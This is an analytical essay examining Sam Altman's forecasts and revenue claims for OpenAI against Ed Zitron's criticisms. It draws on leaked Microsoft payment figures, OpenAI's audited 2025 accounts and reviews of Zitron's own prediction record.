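Altman set out the economic reasoning in "Three Observations", a post from February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources required. If one step takes ten times as much computing, two steps take a hundred times as much. By itself, this would be a good reason to stop investing. But Altman also observed that the cost of using AI at a given level falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of each further step grows so fast that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

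The first two observations concern measurable things, but the case for the spending depends on the third, which is a guess about what smarter machines will be worth. Altman made the same appeal more emotionally that September, in "Abundant Intelligence". He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth. Nobody would want to choose between the two, he wrote, "so let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. This is the clearest example of what Zitron complains about, because Altman made a firm request for data centers on the basis of a cure he described only as possible.

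The largest of four notable sums is the $7 trillion for chips that Zitron mocked in "False Prophet". Altman has not raised it, and OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of spring 2026 would cover less than 2% of it.

Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with Oracle and SoftBank, exists at least in part. In September 2025 Altman stood at its main site, in Abilene, Texas, and said it was "just a small fraction of what we're building". In April 2026 Zitron reported, citing sources there, that Oracle had finished two of the eight buildings due by the end of the year and was earning money from them. In the same essay he lists "the entire Stargate project" among deals that don't exist, which his own reporting contradicts. It would be fairer to say that OpenAI and its partners had announced far more than they had built.

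OpenAI has also agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle. Zitron says that as of that April, OpenAI was paying only a small fraction of the eventual cost because Oracle hadn't built most of the capacity. Oracle had taken on $38 billion of debt in 2025 and was raising another $50 billion, which Zitron says was all to build for OpenAI. In early 2026, according to a CNBC report that Zitron quotes, OpenAI told investors it had a target of spending about $600 billion on computing by 2030. He calls this insane, and notes that Microsoft, with hundreds of billions in annual revenue, has operating expenses of about $42 billion a quarter. Spread over five years, $600 billion is $30 billion a quarter, while OpenAI was then reporting revenue of about $6 billion a quarter.

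Zitron questions whether OpenAI can afford its spending commitments. He quotes a report in The Information that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told colleagues she wasn't sure revenue growth would support them, or that OpenAI would need to put so much money into servers. He also reports that $35 billion from Amazon, part of the spring funding round, depends on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public.

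A company that promises to buy more than it can now pay for is making a bet, which is not in itself a lie. Oracle and SoftBank could see that OpenAI was losing money when they joined that bet. Zitron's criticisms of the construction also conflict. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (April 2026) points out that he faults the companies both for building too many data centers and for failing to build the ones they announced. Delays would reduce a glut, so failing to build would partly protect the companies from the effects of overbuilding.

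### How Zitron's own forecasts have done

If language models had peaked in 2024, none of these sums could make sense. Luu's 2026 review is the most detailed check on that claim. He asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read the posts and corrected the list where he thought ChatGPT had misread them. He dropped unfalsifiable predictions and scored only those that had come due. He criticizes Zitron's reasoning as much as the accuracy of his predictions.

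Zitron's predictions that progress would stop were the most clearly wrong. He expected hallucinations to hold models back, but Luu explains that programmers could work around them even in 2024 by having a model write code, run tests and fix failures in a loop until every test passed. The model still made mistakes, but far fewer reached the user. Luu says a shortage of training text didn't have to stop progress either, because laboratories could generate practice problems and train models on those.

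Zitron repeatedly said that generative AI had not changed. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu allows that people exaggerate in such remarks. But together, the two remarks imply very little improvement from late 2023 to early 2026, which anyone who used the models during those years would find hard to believe.

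Luu also tests Zitron's explanation of why Altman's promises won support, which is that big technology companies took up AI because they had run out of ways to grow. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $47 billion to $83 billion. Zitron also said that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

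Luu is almost certain that his review contains errors, and says that he gets sloppy when he reads a long run of bad reasoning. Ideally, several people would have scored the predictions independently. After publication, he corrected one entry because a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant a different OpenAI model. Luu is also plainly exasperated with Zitron, which could have biased his grading. He nevertheless defends Zitron against critics who say he predicted OpenAI's collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out because it was close to a tautology. A percentage score would mean little with a sample chosen this way, but the finding about stalled progress doesn't depend on one.

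Altman and Zitron also made conflicting claims about efficiency. In 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI "isn't getting much more efficient". The Argument puts the cost of GPT-4's level of performance, three years after that model's release, at about a thousandth of what it was, which matches Altman's rate of a tenfold fall each year. Zitron argued in the mid-2025 essay that only prices had fallen, and that the companies' real costs were unknown. Discounting may well explain some of the fall, but it's hard to see how it alone could explain a thousandfold drop.

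None of this makes Altman a good forecaster. Luu had earlier reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong as well, including those of Kurzweil, whose claimed accuracy of 86% was 7% by Luu's count. Luu thinks Zitron resembles Kurzweil in reverse, because he keeps predicting no progress where Kurzweil predicts enormous progress, and both move the date when their predictions fail. Luu found that by late 2025 most of Zitron's new predictions were either unfalsifiable or not yet due. Zitron had written that attaching dates to them wasn't very useful, a defense Altman could also use for his prediction of a singularity.

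Zitron has not said much in reply. According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, when Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, he said that he had learned a lot in the two years since, an answer the article describes as a brush-off. In one interview Luu describes, the host said that the models had clearly improved, and Zitron answered, "have they?" Luu adds that by mid-2026 he was admitting to limited improvement. His main argument is now financial. "Fundamentally there is no ROI in AI", he told the host of Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* in June 2026, meaning no return on the investment. But even very capable machines could fail to earn a return if they cost too much to run or if competition drives their price down. This argument differs from the one he made in 2024 and gives no reason to think that Altman's forecasts are false.

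### What the models can do

Luu reports that with a few minutes of human effort, AI can now write a new engine for searching text by pattern, with its own compiler, and use it to speed up an existing search tool. He estimates that before language models, hiring people with the skills to do this would probably have cost at least a million dollars. He adds that AI has improved very rapidly in mathematics and the sciences. Platformer noted that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that could find previously unknown security holes in decades-old open-source software.

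Altman had said that systems that find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and a security hole that programmers had overlooked for decades arguably counts as one such insight. The rapid progress in mathematics and the sciences also reflects badly on Zitron's mid-2025 essay, which mocked the line "discover new science." Zitron was right that Altman had given his brother a poor answer. A better interviewer would have asked which problems Altman meant and how anyone would know. But Zitron treated the poor answer as evidence about the technology, and a forecast can come true even if it is badly defended.

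The test that Altman set in Die Welt is harder to apply. People had missed those security holes, but they may have been able to find them. Before calling something a discovery that humans "cannot make on their own", one would want some evidence that people had run out of ideas, and such evidence exists for few problems.

Ordinary work has changed less. A Gallup poll that Platformer cited in April 2026 found some productivity gains from AI but no fundamental change in how people do their jobs. Individual users can still get a lot out of AI. The Argument's critic pays $100 a month for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and considers it worth well over that. He uses it for tasks ranging from reproducing academic papers to finding the cheapest copies of books missing from a school library. Luu had both ChatGPT and Claude check his review of Zitron for errors. He found such checks nearly useless a year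 earlier but now calls them "halfway decent". Both chatbots caught real mistakes, though ChatGPT also marked some of his jokes as errors.

In "Three Observations", Altman imagined a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days, but that needed a lot of supervision and was "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". That describes AI in 2026 much better than Zitron's amber metaphor does. Such an agent is still a long way from superintelligence, which remains a forecast and by definition has to beat the best experts in nearly every field, including at the dull parts of their jobs.

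### Does Altman believe it?

Zitron writes that Altman speaks in hyperbole "to pump the value of his stock", and gives as his example "basically every time he talks about Superintelligence". Altman says he has no stock in OpenAI, but he certainly needs its investors. Even if he has a financial motive to predict superintelligence, he may be basing the prediction on evidence, and it may prove correct either way.

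Showing that Altman was lying would require evidence of what he thought, such as a message giving a colleague a much later date than he had given the public, or testimony from a researcher who told him that the method wouldn't work and heard him agree. Zitron offers no such evidence. He relies on Altman's motive and his record of misleading people about other things. That record is a good reason to want proof before believing Altman, but it can't show which of his statements he disbelieves. Farrow, who knows the record as well as anyone, thinks that Altman often believes what he says as he says it. Friar's doubts come closer to the evidence needed because they come from inside the company, but they were about the bills and don't show what Altman himself thought.

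Altman's conduct can also be evidence of what he believes, and Platformer's column, which takes the danger of AI seriously, offers better evidence of this kind than Zitron's essays do. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Altman says that democratic governments should control AI, but OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have set safety standards, lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law, and backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for some serious harms. This record is consistent with Altman thinking the danger is imaginary, but also with his thinking it is real and trusting himself more than he trusts legislators. The second possibility worries his safety-minded critics.

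Zitron could have made more of the Altman statement most open to a charge of lying. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". This described what the company then knew, or thought it knew, rather than forecasting what it would do, so it could have been false on the day he published it. He qualified the claim with "as we have traditionally understood it", and a month later he called AGI "a weakly defined term". But OpenAI researchers' messages from that winter would probably show whether they shared that confidence.

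## What Altman said about OpenAI's revenue

Sam Altman and Satya Nadella appeared on the BG2 podcast on October 31, 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital and holds shares in OpenAI, asked how a company with reported revenue of $13 billion a year could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). He added that revenue was growing steeply, and that he would love to see people who bet against OpenAI's stock "get burned". When Gerstner later mentioned estimates of more than $100 billion a year by 2028 or 2029, Altman interrupted, "How about '27?"

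Zitron usually reports the first remark as a claim about all of 2025. That is a natural reading, since Gerstner had asked about annual revenue, but "we're doing" can also describe the current pace of sales. In late 2025 the two figures were very different.

### How annualized revenue works

Startups often report annualized revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. If a company takes in $1.66 billion in four weeks, multiplying by 12 gives about $19.9 billion, and multiplying by 13 gives about $21.6 billion. Multiplying by 13 is more accurate because 12 four-week periods cover only 48 weeks. In two 2026 essays on Where's Your Ed At, Zitron quotes different reports from The Information on which method OpenAI uses. "The Hater's Guide to OpenAI", published in April, quotes one saying that OpenAI multiplies by 13, while "What Happens If OpenAI Dies", published in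 August, quotes another saying that it multiplies by 12.

The choice of period can matter more than the multiplier. In March 2026, according to the second of those reports, OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by the four-week method, but would have been roughly $30 billion based on the latest week alone. Zitron rightly objects that a company can pick a busy stretch, such as the weeks after a product launch, and present it as normal. But a fast-growing company's annualized revenue will be well above its revenue for the year even if it doesn't pick a favorable period. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion in June 2025 and $21.4 billion at the end of December, while its revenue for the whole year was about $13 billion.

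### The leaked Microsoft figures

Zitron questioned Altman's remark within days. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, he started with the $4.3 billion in revenue that The Information had reported for the first half of 2025, added a little over $1 billion a month, and estimated that OpenAI's revenue had reached about $8 billion by the end of September. He promised to report anything that contradicted his estimate.

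OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under their agreement. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports that the payments shown in documents he had seen totaled $865.9 million from January to September 2025. If that was 20% of OpenAI's revenue, the company took in about $4.33 billion over those nine months.

| Period | Payments to Microsoft | Implied revenue, at least | Other figure at the time |
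|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion (press reports) |
| First half of 2025 | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion (The Information) |
| January to September 2025 | $865.9 million | $4.33 billion | about $8 billion (Zitron's estimate) |

The documents also showed that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion in those nine months on inference, which means running its models to answer users. That was twice the implied revenue.

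Zitron put "at least" in front of nearly every implied figure and admitted that he couldn't reconcile the figures with earlier reporting. He also warned that the documents might leave out Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, quoting a passage from The Verge which explained that Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and passes 20% of that revenue to OpenAI. Still, he could not see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion for the year, or any basis for Altman's claim of "well more".

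The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* relayed TechCrunch's explanation that the leaked payments were net, meaning that Microsoft had already subtracted what it owed OpenAI. If OpenAI owes Microsoft $100 and Microsoft owes OpenAI $30, only $70 changes hands. Dividing $70 by 0.20 gives revenue of $350 instead of the correct $500, because each dollar subtracted from the payment lowers the estimate by $5. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* later confirmed that money had flowed both ways when it announced that Microsoft "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI".

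This explanation accounts for much of the discrepancy in 2024. In the middle of that year, The Information reported that about 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue came from its cut of Microsoft's sales. Five percent of $3.7 billion is $185 million, and adding that back to the leaked payments raises the implied revenue to about $3.4 billion.

This explanation works less well for 2025. Zitron has since reported that Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million that year. Even if all of it fell in the first half, adding it back would raise the implied revenue for those six months to $3.8 billion, $500 million short of the reported $4.3 billion. The documents probably left out something else, but it isn't clear what.

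### How "at least" became "a mere"

By April 2026 Zitron had dropped most of his caution. He complained that news outlets kept reporting that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, which he thought "very unlikely" because OpenAI would have had to make $8 billion in the last quarter. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be misleading their investors, though he could not "say for certain". Two days later, in "The Hater's Guide to OpenAI", he claimed that every story about OpenAI's revenue except his own "massively overinflates its sales". He also described revenue for the first half of 2025 as "a mere $2.27 billion", having earlier put it at "at least $2.273 billion".

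Zitron had treated a minimum as an estimate, and he should have suspected the mistake when it implied an impossible last quarter. If the full-year and nine-month figures can't both be right, either may be wrong, and he had himself written that the nine-month figure might be incomplete. His own earlier estimate of $8 billion by September would have left about $5 billion for the last quarter, which is ordinary for a company growing as fast as OpenAI was.

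Zitron also subtracted Microsoft's 20% share from the revenue figures that other reporters had published. That cut $4.3 billion for the first half to $3.44 billion, and $13.1 billion for the year to a little over $10 billion. But revenue is what customers pay, and OpenAI's payment to Microsoft is a cost that doesn't reduce it.

Accountants sometimes leave a partner's cut out of revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer paying $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and has to deliver the product. When somebody subscribes to ChatGPT directly, OpenAI does both, so it properly counts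 the whole price. Subtracting Microsoft's cut, as Zitron did, helps show how much money OpenAI has left to spend, but it doesn't show that anyone overstated sales. He then compared the $3.44 billion left after removing Microsoft's cut with his own figure of $2.27 billion, from which he hadn't removed it.

Zitron had similar trouble with Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Luu quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who checked the spreadsheet Zitron had used to calculate it. Zitron had skipped the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one. He arrived at $3.6 billion and suspected something improper. Correcting the dates removed the discrepancy.

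### The audited accounts

In June 2026 somebody gave Zitron OpenAI's audited financial statements, which the Financial Times independently verified. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* with hardly any comment, saying they needed none.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
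| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $5.09 billion | $38.53 billion |

The last line is the source of the "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline, but it is the least informative. Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into equity, which American accounting rules treat as debts. As OpenAI's valuation rose, so did the value of these rights, and OpenAI had to record a loss even though it paid out no cash. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this charge came to roughly $30 billion and should not recur. Zitron mentions the charge in his post but not in the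 headline. The operating loss, which excludes it, grew about 2.4 times to $20.92 billion, while revenue grew 3.5 times.

The accounts also refute Zitron's April accusation. If OpenAI had made only $4.33 billion by the end of September, it would have needed $8.74 billion in the last three months of the year to reach $13.07 billion. Its revenue the following quarter was $5.7 billion, so sales would have had to soar and then immediately fall by about a third, when all the reporting showed them rising.

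Leaked documents still warrant some caution. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment because she had not seen the papers and expected final versions to come out when OpenAI went public. But Zitron had a strong motive to find a lower revenue figure, and the figure he published was higher than he had thought possible.

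### Was Altman's statement true?

Taken as a claim about the year's revenue, Altman's "well more" than $13 billion was an exaggeration. In "What Happens If OpenAI Dies", Zitron points out that revenue exceeded $13 billion by only $70 million, or about half of one percent. He adds that SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, accounted for $862 million of the total. Without that money, OpenAI would have finished the year below $13 billion.

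Altman's remark was accurate as a claim about the current pace. Subtracting the reported $4.3 billion for the first half from the audited total leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half, a pace of more than $17 billion a year. Zitron wrote in April that Altman, if pressed, would say he had meant annualized revenue, and that this "was likely true based on OpenAI's stylized math". He grouped the remark with statements that resemble lies but are hard to call lies.

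Zitron's criticism is about right, and more careful than his accusation against OpenAI in the same essay. Altman's remark was misleading about the year, and he could have avoided this by adding "at the current rate". He also had a reason to pick the more flattering figure, because Gerstner had just asked how OpenAI would pay its bills. But nobody has shown that Altman was lying, and the pace he apparently had in mind was real. His remark also did little to answer Gerstner, because even at $20 billion a year, $1.4 trillion is about seventy years of revenue.

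Zitron got a real scoop, and it refuted his own earlier claim. Nick Heer of the blog Pixel Envy makes both points in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*. He scolds Reuters and other outlets for crediting the accounts to the Financial Times alone, and he calls Zitron's story of inflated sales "complete hogwash", an example of conspiracy thinking in which Zitron misread some numbers because the misreading suited him. Heer is wrong, though, that OpenAI's operating loss is shrinking. It more than doubled, although it fell relative to revenue, from $2.37 for each dollar of sales to $1.60. And a committed conspiracy theorist might have withheld the $13.07 billion figure, which Zitron published prominently and without excuses. But Zitron didn't include a correction. When he uses the figure in August to mock Altman's "well more", he doesn't mention that he had called it very unlikely four months before.

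Garrison Lovely thinks the accounts further weaken Zitron's case. In Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, he calculates OpenAI's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Zitron had long argued that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. With a positive margin, enough growth could in principle cover the fixed costs. But gross margin leaves out training and marketing. One of Lovely's readers, who has a background in startups, objected that the cost of winning customers matters as much as the cost of serving them. The accounts support this objection, since subtracting sales and marketing turns the $5.57 billion of gross profit into a loss of $160 million, before any training costs. On training, Lovely replies that he never called OpenAI profitable. The leaked inference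 bill that Zitron reported for nine months, $8.67 billion, is also larger than the cost of revenue for the whole year, so OpenAI may have recorded some inference under research or marketing, which would make the margin look higher than it is.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

OpenAI made a worse misstatement of revenue in the autumn of 2026, though there is no sign that Altman made it himself. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that, according to sources familiar with the finances, sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, the figure for annual recurring revenue was $50 billion instead of nearly $70 billion. According to Mills, the higher figure had come from information given to investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic on equal terms, so it included the full value of sales through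 partners.

That would be a reasonable comparison if OpenAI had labeled it. But the Financial Times reported that when it asked in September, OpenAI described the $70 billion as "net", which would mean partners' cuts had already been subtracted. If so, OpenAI made a false statement, though possibly because someone confused the terms. In *Annualized Enron Rate*, Zitron (2026) quotes this passage, which was better evidence for his case than anything he had offered in April, but chooses not to spend much time on the difference between gross and net.

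Zitron criticizes annualized revenue itself, which he says has "absolutely no value" to anyone except the company and its investors. He has a point that usage-based spending on AI can drop at any time, unlike a subscription or a contract. But the measure has been a fair guide to OpenAI's subsequent revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 implied about $5.4 billion a quarter, and the company brought in $5.7 billion the next quarter.

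Audited figures in a public filing would be better for everyone. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, but had not decided when to sell them (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Later that month the New York Times reported that OpenAI had put off the sale until 2027.

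By November 3, in *Running Dry*, Zitron (2026) was asking whether OpenAI could keep raising money. It had sought $30 billion from investors and got $11 billion, which he said would not pay for one quarter's computing. He also called its growth tepid because revenue had risen only from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. Within days, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported a rise of nearly 50%, which made that description out of date. In April Zitron had written that if OpenAI soon announced annualized revenue of $35 billion or $40 billion, readers would know it was "just making shit up". The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $40 billion a year, and because it covers a full quarter, it doesn't depend on choosing a favorable four-week period.

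His worry about costs has held up better. OpenAI's operating loss for that quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so its losses still exceeded its revenue. Growth then stalled again. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that annualized revenue at the end of November was unchanged from two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections.

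Altman's "How about '27?" was a forecast of $100 billion in revenue in 2027, and it can't be tested for another year. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and at its November pace it would finish the year near $35 billion. It would have to almost triple that to meet the forecast. The company's own projections, as Zitron described them in August, showed revenue only doubling.
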